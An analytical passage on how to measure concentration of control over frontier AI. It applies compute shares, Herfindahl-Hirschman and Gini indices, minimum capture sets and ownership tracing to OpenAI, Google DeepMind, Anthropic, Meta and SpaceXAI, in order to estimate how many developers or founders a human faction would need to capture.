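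The count should also specify the scale at which an organization can run a system. One server can answer questions for an office, but a faction that wanted to replace a civil service would need thousands. A university and a cloud company may both be able to run the same model, but with very different consequences.

With closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, the large cloud companies are the hardest to classify. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell access to Anthropic's models from their own data centres, and Epoch estimates that this takes roughly a tenth of Anthropic's total compute. Microsoft also sells access to OpenAI's models this way, and OpenAI has received no share of that revenue since a renegotiation in April 2026. The measurer should record whether each cloud company can direct these models or only withhold them. It is even less clear whether to count Oracle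 and CoreWeave, which rent machines to OpenAI, because they house the hardware but OpenAI runs the models.

This kind of list doesn't work for *open-weight* models, which anyone may download. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, examined 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing these models, between June 2020 and August 2025. Until late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI accounted for 40 to 60 per cent of downloads. In the final year, Chinese developers accounted for 17 per cent of downloads of models less than a year old, American developers for 16 per cent, and people with no known affiliation for a third. The most popular account, with 16 per cent, belonged to a community group, one of many intermediaries that convert other developers' models into more convenient forms. These copies would remain even if the original developer withdrew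 the model.

Download counts do not measure how many people can run a near-frontier model, because they include much smaller models. Two of the ten most popular recent models have a billion parameters or fewer and can run on an ordinary laptop. Estimating how many people own capable enough hardware would also help little, since none of them can withhold a model that is already public.

It is more useful to measure how many months the best open-weight model trails the best closed one. Suppose the gap is six months and a closed model becomes good enough to do the work of a government department in January. Until July, a faction that wants to use AI for that work needs the developer's cooperation or a stolen copy. From July it needs only chips and people who can operate them, even if all five American developers refuse to help. A short lag therefore makes developers less able to stop such a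 faction. But it also reduces the danger of one faction having exclusive access, because its opponents can download the same open-weight model, and capturing a developer gives the faction only a six-month advantage. The measurer should report the lag beside the count and specify which danger it concerns.

### The American count

Epoch's five developers make a reasonable core list for the United States, and the main candidates to join them are Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia.

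Epoch included Microsoft among the companies with enough hardware for large-scale training and checked the company's recent releases exhaustively, but none of the 33 models was Microsoft's. Microsoft could train a frontier model if it chose to, and it already runs other companies' models.

Amazon had deployed 1.4 million Trainium2 chips by early 2026, equal to about 920,000 H100e. Epoch thinks Anthropic may have been using about 58 per cent of them at the end of 2025, which would leave nearly 390,000 H100e for Amazon and its other customers. Amazon has no model on the list either, but its absence is weaker evidence than Microsoft's, because Epoch looked only briefly at companies outside its main group.

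Nvidia has trained a large model, Nemotron-4 340B, with an estimated 1.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. That is above the EU's threshold but well under a tenth of the compute used to train Grok-3. Nvidia's main power is over everyone else's supply of chips, which a list of trainers does not capture.

| Rule | American actors | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Trained a model with at least 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP (mid-2025) | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Nvidia, Inflection | 7 |
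| Trained a model with over 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP (mid-2025) | xAI, perhaps Anthropic | 1–2 |
| Trained a model with at least a tenth of the largest run's compute (mid-2025) | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI | 5 |
| Has at least half as much compute as the largest user (end of 2025) | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta | 4 |
| Core list plus reserves that could join | The five, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia | 8 |
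| Runs a closed frontier model at scale (2026) | The five, Microsoft, Amazon | 7 |

The capture rule determines whether it is worse to count too few companies or too many. If control of any one developer is enough, leaving out a capable company understates the risk. At the 5 per cent chance used earlier, adding the three reserves raises the risk from 22.6 to 33.7 per cent. If the faction needs all of them, the worse mistake is to include companies that could not really resist. In that case, the count should start with the core list and add reserves only when they have a working system.

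### A country with no frontier developer

France and Saudi Arabia each have one company that has trained a model with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, Mistral in France and Aramco in Saudi Arabia. Neither country has a company that has trained a model with at least a tenth of Grok-3's compute. Most countries have no company that meets either threshold. A count of zero does not make a country safe, because a faction can use AI that somebody else trained.

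In a hypothetical country, a state telephone company owns 8,000 H100s, a foreign cloud company has a data centre with 20,000, and a university has 400. The interior ministry buys access to an American model over the internet. All three chip owners can run an open-weight model the size of Llama 3.1 405B. If a faction around the head of state needs a thousand copies, at eight chips each, only the telephone company and the cloud company have enough chips. The faction would already control the telephone company, because the government appoints its head. The cloud company's directors are abroad and can refuse to help, although soldiers could still occupy the data centre.

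The ministry does not count as able to run a frontier system, because the American developer can cut off its access. The developer's ability to do this gives the country some protection against its own government, but only until an open-weight model is good enough for the ministry's purposes. The ministry could then run that model on the telephone company's chips.

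## Calculating concentration from shares of compute

A count of developers gives SpaceXAI the same weight as OpenAI, which had nearly three times as much compute at the end of 2025. Concentration indices account for size by combining developers' shares of compute into a single number, but each index leaves out different information.

The table uses Epoch AI's median estimates of the compute that the five American developers were using in December 2025.

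| Developer | Compute (thousand H100e) | Share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743 | 28.4% | 809 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583 | 25.8% | 668 |
| Anthropic | 1,190 | 19.4% | 377 |
| Meta | 996 | 16.3% | 264 |
| SpaceXAI | 615 | 10.0% | 101 |
| Total | 6,127 | 100% | 2,219 |

### From shares to an index

The *k-firm share* is the sum of the *k* largest shares. Here the two-firm share is 54.3 per cent and the three-firm share is 73.7 per cent. The measure is easy to explain, but it does not show how compute is divided among the largest developers. The two-firm share is 54 per cent whether the top two developers hold 27 per cent each or one holds 53 per cent and the other holds 1 per cent.

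The *Herfindahl-Hirschman index* (HHI) is the sum of the squared percentage shares, the total of the last column:

HHI = s<sub>1</sub><sup>2</sup> + s<sub>2</sub><sup>2</sup> + … + s<sub>n</sub><sup>2</sup>

Squaring gives large developers extra weight, so one with 30 per cent of the compute adds nine times as much to the score as one with 10 per cent. A single developer with all the compute would score 10,000. Five equal developers would score 2,000, so nine-tenths of the 2,219 comes from the number of developers listed and only 219 points from differences in their size. Deciding which developers to list therefore matters far more than measuring each one's compute precisely.

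Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the *effective number* of developers, which is 4.5. Compute is as concentrated among the five developers as it would be among 4.5 developers with equal shares.

Two countries with almost the same HHI can differ in how many developers a faction needs to control to get most of the compute. Suppose one country has a developer with 51 per cent of the compute and 49 others with 1 per cent each. Its HHI is 2,650. Another country has four equal developers and an HHI of 2,500. The faction needs one developer in the first country and three in the second, since two would give it exactly half.

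Some researchers prefer Shannon entropy, which is the sum of each share multiplied by its logarithm, with the sign reversed. *SoK* (2022), a survey of blockchain research, points out that entropy is more sensitive to small holders than the HHI is, and less sensitive to large ones. The entropy of the five shares converts to an effective number of 4.7. The HHI is usually the better choice for studying capture, because a faction gains little from capturing a developer with few chips.

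The *Gini coefficient* measures inequality and is best known from studies of income. *How Decentralized is the Governance of Blockchain-based Finance* (2021) gives a convenient formula. Rank the *n* holders from smallest to largest and let x<sub>i</sub> be the amount held by the one at rank *i*. Then:

G = Σ (2i − n − 1) x<sub>i</sub> ÷ (n Σ x<sub>i</sub>)

The result is 0 when everyone holds the same amount and approaches 1 when one holder among many has nearly everything. For the five developers it is 0.19. A low value does not show that control is widely spread, because the result would be 0 for two developers with equal shares as well as for two hundred.

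The Gini coefficient is also very sensitive to small holders. If twenty start-ups with 5,000 H100e each were added to the American list, they would together have only 1.6 per cent of the new total. The HHI would fall slightly to 2,148, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind would still have a majority, but the Gini coefficient would jump from 0.19 to 0.82.

Srinivasan and Lee ran into this problem with cryptocurrencies in *Quantifying Decentralization*. If they counted everyone on Earth, most of whom own no bitcoin, the Gini coefficient was above 0.99. They instead counted only accounts worth more than $500,000, and admitted that the cut-off was imperfect.

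### The minimum capture set

Srinivasan and Lee proposed a measure of how many participants someone would have to compromise to control a blockchain, a shared record that many computers maintain together. In Bitcoin, whoever controls most of the computing power that adds new entries can decide what goes into the record. The measure, called the Nakamoto coefficient after Bitcoin's pseudonymous inventor, is the smallest number of participants who together hold at least 51 per cent of that power.

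For AI, the *minimum capture set* is the smallest number of actors a faction must capture to satisfy the capture rule. If the rule is a share *t* of compute, this is the number of developers whose shares must be added, from largest to smallest, before the total passes *t*. For a majority of the five developers' compute, the number is two, because OpenAI has 28.4 per cent and adding Google DeepMind brings the total to 54.3 per cent.

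The number of developers a faction needs depends on the threshold. It needs one to control a quarter of the compute, three for two-thirds, and four for three-quarters. Srinivasan and Lee also allowed for different thresholds, suggesting that an attacker might need 75 per cent of a cryptocurrency's exchanges but only 51 per cent of its computing power.

The Gini coefficient does not measure how many parties an attacker would need to control. In a hypothetical example, a thousand exchanges have a Gini coefficient of 0.8 and ten miners (the operators who add entries to the record) have one of 0.7. The exchanges look more concentrated, but an attacker might need to control 57 of them and only three of the miners.

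*Are Crypto Ecosystems (De)centralizing?* (2025) identifies two weaknesses in the measure. It makes sense only if there is a threshold at which a group gains control, and it contains no information about anyone outside the set. If a hundred small developers shared the other 46 per cent instead of three large ones, the smallest majority would still be the same two developers, though the three could probably resist them better than the hundred could.

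A further weakness is that the smallest set may not be the easiest to capture. OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the only pair of developers with a majority of the compute, but nine of the ten possible groups of three also have one. If the two largest developers each had a 1 per cent chance of capture, the chance of capturing both would be 0.01 per cent. A faction that captured OpenAI and two smaller developers would also have a majority, and if each smaller developer had a 20 per cent chance of capture, the chance of capturing all three would be 0.04 per cent.

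If each of the five developers has an independent 5 per cent chance of capture, adding up the probabilities of every combination that holds a majority of the compute gives the faction about a 0.32 per cent chance of controlling that majority. Its chance of capturing at least three of the five developers was 0.12 per cent, so their unequal sizes nearly triple the risk in this example.

Some published studies give an HHI but not the shares behind it. *Statistical Confidence in Mining Power Estimates for PoW Blockchains* (2024) shows what can be inferred from the HHI alone. A developer with more than 50 per cent of the total adds more than 50<sup>2</sup>, or 2,500, points to the HHI, however small the other shares are. If the HHI is 2,500 or less, a faction therefore cannot gain a majority by capturing one developer. More generally, if *k* developers hold a majority between them, the HHI must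 be above 2,500 ÷ *k*, so if it is 1,250 or less, a faction would have to capture at least three developers to gain a majority.

The reverse does not hold. Two equal developers have an HHI of 5,000, and neither has a majority.

### Rerunning the numbers

Epoch gives a 90 per cent interval for each estimate. OpenAI's is 1.251 to 2.185 million H100e, Google DeepMind's is 1.008 to 2.549 million, Anthropic's is 0.842 to 1.717 million, Meta's is 0.606 to 1.638 million and SpaceXAI's is 0.551 to 0.700 million. The table shows how concentration changes at the ends of these ranges.

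| Estimates used | HHI | Effective number | Two largest | Minimum capture set for a majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All medians | 2,219 | 4.5 | 54.3% | 2 |
| All low ends | 2,185 | 4.6 | 53.1% | 2 |
| All high ends | 2,252 | 4.4 | 53.9% | 2 |
| OpenAI and Google DeepMind low, others median | 2,096 | 4.8 | 48.2% | 3 |
| Meta high, others median | 2,187 | 4.6 | 49.9% | 3 |
| Google DeepMind high, others low | 2,808 | 3.6 | 65.5% | 2 |

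Raising or lowering all the estimates together changes the results little, because the shares stay roughly the same. The results change more if some developers have more compute than Epoch estimates and others have less. Within Epoch's ranges, the HHI can be as low as about 2,060 or as high as about 2,810. The minimum capture set is always two or three developers, because no developer can reach half of the total and the largest three of the five always have at least 60 per cent.

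The row with OpenAI and Google DeepMind both at their low ends is an extreme case. If the two estimates are independent, there is only a 1 in 400 chance that both true figures are that low. But the two developers would lose their majority if their combined compute were only 16 per cent below Epoch's medians, because at those medians they have 525,000 H100e more than the other three.

A rough check is to treat the five estimates as independent bell curves as wide as Epoch's ranges. OpenAI and Google DeepMind then together have a majority about 78 per cent of the time, and another pair does in some of the remaining cases. The minimum capture set therefore probably has two members, but possibly three.

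A better method would use the models behind the estimates. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) describes how these models combine uncertain quantities, such as power capacity and spending, by drawing many random values for each. Epoch reports the 5th and 95th percentiles of the results and says that some guesswork goes into the inputs. Someone measuring concentration could calculate the HHI and minimum capture set for every draw and report how often each result occurred. If one assumption affects several developers, each draw should use the same value for all of them.

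The result also depends on how each firm's compute is defined. Increasing OpenAI's compute by a quarter, to include the machines Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers, would raise the HHI to 2,331 and the two-firm share to 57.3 per cent.

### A share of what?

These percentages are shares of the compute used by five developers, who do not have all the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. New chips take time to install, so about 16 million were operating if the delay is three months, or about 12 million if it is six.

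Changing the denominator multiplies each developer's share by the same factor, and multiplies the developers' part of the HHI by the square of that factor. The five developers had 38.3 per cent of the 16 million, so their part of the HHI is 2,219 × 0.383<sup>2</sup>, or about 325 points.

The next table repeats the calculation for several totals, of which 8 and 10 million are hypothetical national totals. The last column counts only captures among the five listed users, so the true number could be smaller if there is a large user outside the list.

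| Total compute (million H100e) | The five developers' share | Their contribution to the HHI | Number of the five needed for a majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.1 (the five alone) | 100% | 2,219 | 2 |
| 8 (hypothetical country) | 77% | 1,302 | 3 |
| 10 (hypothetical country) | 61% | 833 | 4 |
| 12 (world, six-month delay) | 51% | 578 | 5 |
| 16 (world, three-month delay) | 38% | 325 | Out of reach |
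| 20 (world, all chips sold) | 31% | 208 | Out of reach |

The 325 points are only part of the HHI of world compute, because they leave out the users of the other 62 per cent. Those users would add almost nothing if there are thousands of small ones, and at most about 670 points if none has more compute than OpenAI. The full index would then lie between 325 and 1,000, which is too wide a range for comparing one year with the next.

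Epoch's newsletter gives only world totals, so it has no equivalent figure for the United States. Calculating one would first require choosing whether to count chips located in the country or chips that its companies control anywhere. This choice matters because soldiers can seize a data centre in Texas but not one in Finland, while a captured chief executive may be able to direct both. The developers' figures would have to count chips the same way, but Epoch does not divide them by country.

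The national total should count each chip once and include only chips in operation on the chosen date, converted to H100e in the same way as the developers' chips. Adding Anthropic's rented chips to Amazon's fleet would count many of them twice, since Amazon owns them. The total should also cover universities, companies outside AI, the armed forces and intelligence agencies, although the last two are unlikely to publish what they have.

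The right total depends on the capture rule. If a faction wants to direct the best models, or stop rivals from using theirs against it, the natural denominator is the compute of the frontier developers. If a faction plans to run thousands of copies of an open-weight model, the national total is more relevant, because the faction can use almost any large group of chips. When the national total is used, the list should also include the owners of data centres.

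The two totals may converge. The newsletter's author, who calls the calculation naive, supposes that OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20 per cent of the world's compute and quadruple it every year while the world total triples. Their combined share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80 per cent within five. Because the HHI squares each company's share, their contribution to it would quadruple each time their shares doubled. If the two companies were equal in size, that contribution would rise from 200 points to 3,200 over the five years.

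### Why published figures disagree

In *Artificial Intelligence*, the economist Piyush Akimitsu gives HHIs for the AI industry that range from about 490 to 10,000, depending on what he measures.

The figure of 490 is for frontier models released in 2025, grouped by organisation. Grouping releases by country gives 5,539 for 2026, up from 2,977 in 2023. The 2026 figure is based on only 23 models released by July, so each model accounts for more than 4 per cent of the total. Grouping by country measures competition between countries, and counting a country's developers as one group does not mean that a faction inside the country controls them all.

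Akimitsu calculates a concentration score of 1,149 for the use of models. The shares come from a single day in July 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. The most popular provider had 19 per cent and no other reached 16, so a majority would require at least three providers. But Chinese developers received about 66 per cent of the traffic. Measuring concentration within the United States would mean removing them and recalculating, and the result would still cover only OpenRouter's customers.

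Akimitsu's figure for cloud computing, 1,410, uses revenue in place of installed capacity. The three largest companies have 63 per cent of revenue, so it takes either two or three of them to make a majority. Akimitsu grades the figure as a proxy, the weakest of his four grades of evidence. A cloud company that earns a lot from storing photographs would look powerful on this measure even if it had few AI chips.

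In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) define a company's share as its part of all recorded relationships between organisations, such as sales, investments and partnerships. They searched the web for documents about 36 model developers and used a language model to extract these relationships. For compute and hardware, the HHI is 0.054 on a scale that ends at 1, or 540 on the usual scale, which gives an effective number of about 18 companies out of 740.

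This method counts a small partnership the same as a contract for a million chips. In Cen and colleagues' overall ranking, the data-storage company Snowflake has 481 relationships and xAI has 206, although xAI had one of the largest stocks of AI chips in the world. They say that weighting companies by something like revenue would probably give a higher HHI. They also warn that public documents omit private deals and that their search favours large model developers.

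| What the shares measure | HHI |
|---|---|
| Models released in 2025, by organisation (Akimitsu) | about 490 |
| Documented compute and hardware relationships, 2022–2026 (Cen and colleagues) | 540 |
| Model use on OpenRouter, July 2026 (Akimitsu) | 1,149 |
| Cloud revenue, 2025 (Akimitsu) | 1,410 |
| Compute used by five American developers, December 2025 (Epoch AI's medians) | 2,219 |
| Models released in 2026, by country (Akimitsu) | 5,539 |

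Only the compute row measures the resource a faction would need to train or run models, and it covers just five companies. None of the other rows is a reasonable substitute.

Two indices can also give conflicting results over time. Cen and colleagues conclude that concentration rose as the industry grew, because the Gini coefficient and the share of the top tenth of companies both went up. Yet they report that the effective number also trended upwards, which points to less concentration. When many small companies join an industry, inequality can rise even though the leaders' shares fall. The twenty start-ups had this effect on the American list. The effective number is the better guide for assessing capture.

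Akimitsu's figures are much higher for the materials, parts and machines that chipmakers need. Gallium, a metal used in chips, has an HHI of 9,804 when production is grouped by country, because China produces about 99 per cent of it. Three companies make high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory inside AI chips, and its HHI is 4,174. Advanced packaging, which joins memory and processors together, has an HHI of 8,100 because TSMC does about 90 per cent of it. The machines that print the most advanced chips have an HHI of 10,000 because only ASML makes them.

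He squares only the shares of named companies and treats the remaining share as if it were split among many tiny companies, so his figures are minimums. This makes little difference for packaging, where the HHI would rise only from 8,100 to 8,200 even if a single rival did the other 10 per cent.

Srinivasan and Lee would include such suppliers by dividing a system into its essential parts, finding the minimum capture set for each part and taking the smallest. One company supplies about 86 per cent of AI accelerators, by Akimitsu's figures, so AI would score one. But this works only if control of any one part gives control of the whole. Someone who controlled the chip supplier could delay a developer's next data centre but could not direct the models the developer already runs. Srinivasan and Lee acknowledge that the choice of parts can decide the result. For example, if Ethereum's founder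 counts as an essential part of Ethereum, its score is automatically one.

### What a high index means

American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated when its HHI is above 1,800. Their 2023 Merger Guidelines lowered this threshold from 2,500, and Mondaq's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026) still relies on those guidelines in its review of the third quarter of 2026. The five developers' HHI of 2,219 is above the threshold, but any list of five companies would be, since five equal shares give the minimum of 2,000.

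The mark is also a poor guide to how a merger would affect capture. A merger raises the HHI by twice the product of the two shares. If Meta and SpaceXAI merged, the HHI would rise by 326 points to 2,545, but a faction would still need two developers for a majority. If OpenAI and Google DeepMind merged, the HHI would rise by 1,470 points to 3,689, and a faction would need only the merged developer for a majority.

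Economists are wary of the index even for its original purpose. Akimitsu summarises several warnings from 2019. Berry and colleagues objected to inferring market power directly from concentration. Syverson stressed that conclusions depend on how researchers define and measure market power. Shapiro pointed out that concentration can rise because efficient companies win customers, and that a national figure may not correspond to any market where companies compete.

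Shapiro's point about efficiency matters less for capture, because a faction that captures a company gets the same chips whether the company grew by making better products or by shutting out rivals. A competition authority does want to know which of these happened.

Akimitsu's point about where to draw boundaries matters at least as much. He cites one study that found that concentration in the United States rose nationally between 1990 and 2014 but fell locally. Customers care which shops are nearby, so the local figure may be the right one for studying prices. For capture, the boundary should depend on what a faction can reach and which chips could replace the ones it takes.

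Competition can also keep prices down without preventing a faction from using AI to take control. OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* argues that the important question is whether new companies can continue to challenge the leaders. It finds that the number of developers offering the best performance at some price rose from two to eight in three years, and that each usually stays in that group for only a few months. It also says that data on market shares is hard to obtain and that whether concentration harms competition needs more analysis. The prospect of a new rival next year may restrain prices today, but it does little to stop a faction that needs only three months to act, because the rival does not yet have the chips to resist.

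An input's price can also be misleading. Akimitsu shows that if an input accounts for a share θ of a product's cost, a small percentage rise in the input's price raises the product's cost by θ times that percentage. Gallium makes up so little of a chip's cost that even a large price rise would barely affect that cost, but the manufacturer could not make the chip without gallium. An actor that can withhold an essential input therefore has power that its revenue does not reflect. Anyone measuring concentration should record such actors even when their share of revenue is small.

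If every developer has the same independent chance *p* of being captured, the faction will on average control a share *p* of the compute, no matter how concentrated the compute is. Higher concentration makes the possible outcomes more spread out. The variance of the captured share is p(1 − p) × HHI ÷ 10,000, so it is exactly proportional to the HHI.

With *p* at 5 per cent and an HHI of 2,219, the standard deviation is about 10 percentage points. The faction captures nothing 77 per cent of the time but occasionally gets a large part of the country's compute. With a hundred equal developers, the standard deviation is 2 points, and the faction would nearly always capture something but almost never a majority. A low HHI therefore protects a country well against a faction that needs most of the compute, but much less well against one that needs only a few per cent.

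These calculations treat every name on the list as a separate actor. *How Decentralized is the Governance of Blockchain-based Finance* examined four blockchain finance applications and found that in each one, a hundred or fewer addresses held a majority of the voting tokens. An address is an account, and one person can own several, so even fewer people may have held that majority. Similarly, the five developers would amount to four separate actors if one person had the final say over two of them.

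## Tracing firms to the people who control them

The five American developers all have different controlling owners, so tracing each one to its owners still leaves five actors on the list. But it shows that a faction would have to win over one person at Meta, one at SpaceX, two at Alphabet (Google's parent company), and most of the members of a board or a trust at OpenAI and Anthropic.

The *ultimate controller* of an organisation is whoever has the final say over it. The measurer identifies them by following shareholdings, voting rights and appointment powers to their end.

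### Following the votes upward

The measurer starts with the company that runs the developer and lists everyone who can vote at its shareholder meetings and how many votes each has. The list should also cover anyone who can appoint or remove directors without a general vote, and any special shares, such as one that can block a sale. If another company holds one of these powers, the measurer repeats these steps for that company, until every chain of control ends in a person, a government or a self-standing body. A foundation is self-standing if its directors choose their own successors and no outsider can dismiss them.

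American listed companies publish most of this information, since their proxy statements must name every holder of more than 5 per cent of a class of voting shares. Cen and colleagues' dataset of relationships between AI organisations includes acquisitions and subsidiaries, which helps with the lower steps. However, it covers organisations rather than individuals, so anyone measuring control has to add the people.

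Ownership of the computing hardware may need to be traced separately from ownership of the firms. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* defines ownership informally, without a strict legal test. Outside investors or data-centre builders may own part of a site that Epoch lists under a technology company, as they do at some of xAI's data centres.

La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer (1999) set the pattern for this work in *Corporate Ownership Around the World*, which traced who controlled the 20 largest listed firms in each of 27 rich economies. They treated a shareholder as controlling a firm if it had more than 20 per cent of the votes, directly or through a chain of companies. By that test, 36 per cent of the firms had no controller, families or individuals controlled 30 per cent, and states controlled 18 per cent. With a cut-off of 10 per cent, only 24 per cent of the firms had no controller.

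The method treats votes and profits differently. If a woman owns 30 per cent of a holding company that owns 25 per cent of a developer, her claim on the developer's profits is 30 per cent of 25 per cent, or 7.5 per cent. But under the 20 per cent rule, her stake is enough to control the holding company, so she directs all of its votes, which are 25 per cent of the developer's total.

The shareholding cut-off for control is a convention. A shareholder with 20 per cent may well control a company whose other shareholders each own little, but has no control if somebody else has 51 per cent.

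In *The Network of Global Corporate Control*, Vitali, Glattfelder and Battiston (2011) traced a whole network by following about a million ownership links from 43,060 transnational corporations in a 2007 database. They calculated that 737 shareholders held 80 per cent of the control over these corporations, weighted by revenue. A core of 147 firms, which together owned most of one another, held nearly 40 per cent.

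Most firms in the core were banks, fund managers and other financial companies. Critics such as the physicist Yaneer Bar-Yam objected that owning shares is not the same as controlling a company, because fund managers often hold shares for clients and may not try to direct the companies. The calculation also does not show that the 147 firms ever acted together.

Anthropic shows how large the error can be when control is calculated from shareholdings. Amazon and Google each had a stake worth more than $100 billion at the price of Anthropic's share offering in November 2026, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Each stake was at least 9 per cent of the company, so the calculation would give Google some control over a rival laboratory. But the blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* explains that both companies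 receive a class of share with no general voting rights. Google's influence over Anthropic comes mainly from renting it computers, which belongs in a separate calculation.

### Votes and voting power

A shareholder's power can differ a great deal from its share of the votes. If three shareholders have 40, 35 and 25 per cent, no one has a majority but any two together do, so all three have equal power. If the split is 51, 30 and 19, the largest shareholder can decide any majority vote alone. Yet the Herfindahl-Hirschman index is similar in the two cases, at 3,450 and 3,862.

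Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed a way to calculate this in 1954. If shareholders join a coalition one at a time, the decisive shareholder is the one whose arrival gives it a majority. The *Shapley-Shubik index* is the fraction of all possible orders in which a given shareholder is decisive. If three shareholders hold 40, 35 and 25 per cent, the second to join is always decisive. Each comes second in two of the six possible orders, so each has an index of one third. If they hold 51, 30 and 19 per cent, the largest shareholder is decisive in all six orders.

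The *Banzhaf index* counts the winning coalitions that would lose if a given shareholder left, regardless of the order in which shareholders joined. It then divides that count by the sum of the counts for all shareholders. It gives the same answers in these two examples.

The indices disagree about a more common case, a company with one large shareholder and thousands of small ones. Let the large shareholder have a share *w* of the votes, less than half. In a random order, the small shareholders who arrive before the large one may together hold anything from 0 to 1 − *w* of the votes, with every amount equally likely. The large shareholder is decisive if those small shareholders hold between ½ − *w* and ½, a range of width *w* out of a possible 1 − *w*. Its Shapley-Shubik index is therefore *w* ÷ (1 − *w*), which is 25 per cent for a shareholder with 20 per cent of the votes and 67 per cent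 for one with 40 per cent.

The Banzhaf calculation treats the small shareholders as if each tossed a coin to decide how to vote. If 10,000 of them share 80 per cent of the votes equally, their votes in favour will nearly always come to between 39 and 41 per cent of the total, so the large shareholder's 20 per cent almost always decides the outcome. Leech (2002) calculated both indices for British companies in *An Empirical Comparison of the Performance of Classical Power Indices* and concluded that Banzhaf's fitted the evidence on corporate control much better. This partly supports La Porta and colleagues' cut-off, at least for routine votes. In a contest for control of a company, big funds may campaign and vote together, in which case the coin-tossing assumption fails.

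### Three developers under their founders

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chair and chief executive, held about 61 per cent of the votes but only about 13 per cent of the shares, according to the company's 2025 proxy statement. Nearly all of his shares carry ten votes each, while the public's carry one.

Shares with unequal votes let a founder sell most of a company and keep control. Suppose the founder owns a fraction *b* of the shares, with ten votes each, and everyone else's shares have one vote each. The founder has a majority of the votes when 10*b* is greater than 1 − *b*, which requires owning just over one eleventh of the shares, or about 9.1 per cent.

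Elon Musk has even more control over SpaceX, which absorbed his AI company, xAI, in 2026 and sold shares to the public that June. Semafor's *SpaceX IPO filing lays out Musk’s interplanetary manifesto* reports that the company's prospectus puts his share of the votes at 85 per cent. He is also chief executive, chief technical officer and chair of the nine-member board, according to CNA's *Musk and insiders to retain voting control of SpaceX after IPO*. The president and chief financial officer are powerful, but neither is independent of Musk, because he has the votes to replace the board they answer to.

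In 2025, Larry Page and Sergey Brin each had about a quarter of the votes at Alphabet, and together they had just over half. If all the other shareholders voted as one block, Page, Brin and that block would each have a third of the power, as in the 40/35/25 example. If the two founders always agree, they have all of it. Neither runs the company day to day, so they would have to act through the board. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, can give orders much faster, but the founders can have both replaced.

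The founders' voting majority at Alphabet is small enough to be worth checking every year. When a founder sells or gives away ten-vote shares, the shares usually convert to one-vote shares, so a few large gifts could end that majority.

### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI became a public benefit corporation in 2025, a type of company whose directors must weigh a public purpose against profit. WPXI's *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* describes it as still "technically under the control of a nonprofit". That nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, had about 26 per cent of the shares when OpenAI announced the new structure that October, and Microsoft had about 27. Only the Foundation could appoint and remove the company's directors, but a measure of control based on shareholdings alone would have ranked Microsoft above it.

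The trace ends with the Foundation's directors, who choose their own successors. Most of them also sat on the company's board in 2025, so the two boards do not count as independent controllers. The company has since added outside directors, including the heads of the Brazilian digital bank Nubank and the Bank of New York Mellon, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Expands Board With Fintech, Banking Leaders Ahead Of Potential IPO*. These directors can usefully observe what the company does, but the Foundation can remove them.

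The 2025 arrangement that OpenAI negotiated with the attorneys general of Delaware and California could change before the company sells shares to the public. If investors dislike the structure, a critic quoted by Fortune (2026) would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to relax it. In June 2026, OpenAI was also discussing selling a stake to the federal government, according to Mint's *After Anthropic, OpenAI files for IPO that could top $1 trillion*. The terms were not public, and anyone measuring control would need to know whether the stake carried votes or board seats.

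### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic divides control between two groups. It has five classes of common stock, and the public can buy only one of them (Lichtenberg, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, 2026). Two of the other classes matter most here, and Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the rights each carries.

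Class T belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. Class T lets the trustees elect and remove four of the seven directors. Class F is a single share belonging to a company that seven of the co-founders own. It carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors.

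Each founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so four of them can direct it, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. Job titles don't reliably show who has a vote. Benjamin Mann is often described as a co-founder but has no say over the share. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, the president, each have a vote. If the two always voted together, their combined Shapley-Shubik index would rise from 2/7 to 1/3, but they would still need two more founders' votes to direct the share.

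Control of Anthropic has little to do with share ownership. Amodei had about 245 million ordinary shares in September 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. That is less than 2 per cent of the company.

If each of the seven founders had an independent 5 per cent chance of capture, the chance of capturing at least four would be about 0.02 per cent. But independence is a poor assumption, because some of them met more than a decade ago, they left OpenAI together, and they have remained united since, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

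NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust cannot dismiss Amodei directly. It would have to act through the directors it elects, replacing them first if they refused. The trust is meant to have five trustees. If they decide by simple majority, three of them could replace four directors, and the new directors could dismiss the chief executive.

A faction that controlled four founders could choose three directors and would then need only one of the trust's four directors for a board majority. The trustees could remove that director if they realised in time what was happening.

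It is less clear whether the trust is self-standing. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the original design let a large enough majority of stockholders override the trustees, with the required majority growing over time. In June 2026 Fortune described this as a power to end the trust. On thezvi's reading of the share offering prospectus, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The employees vote through another special class of stock, almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity.

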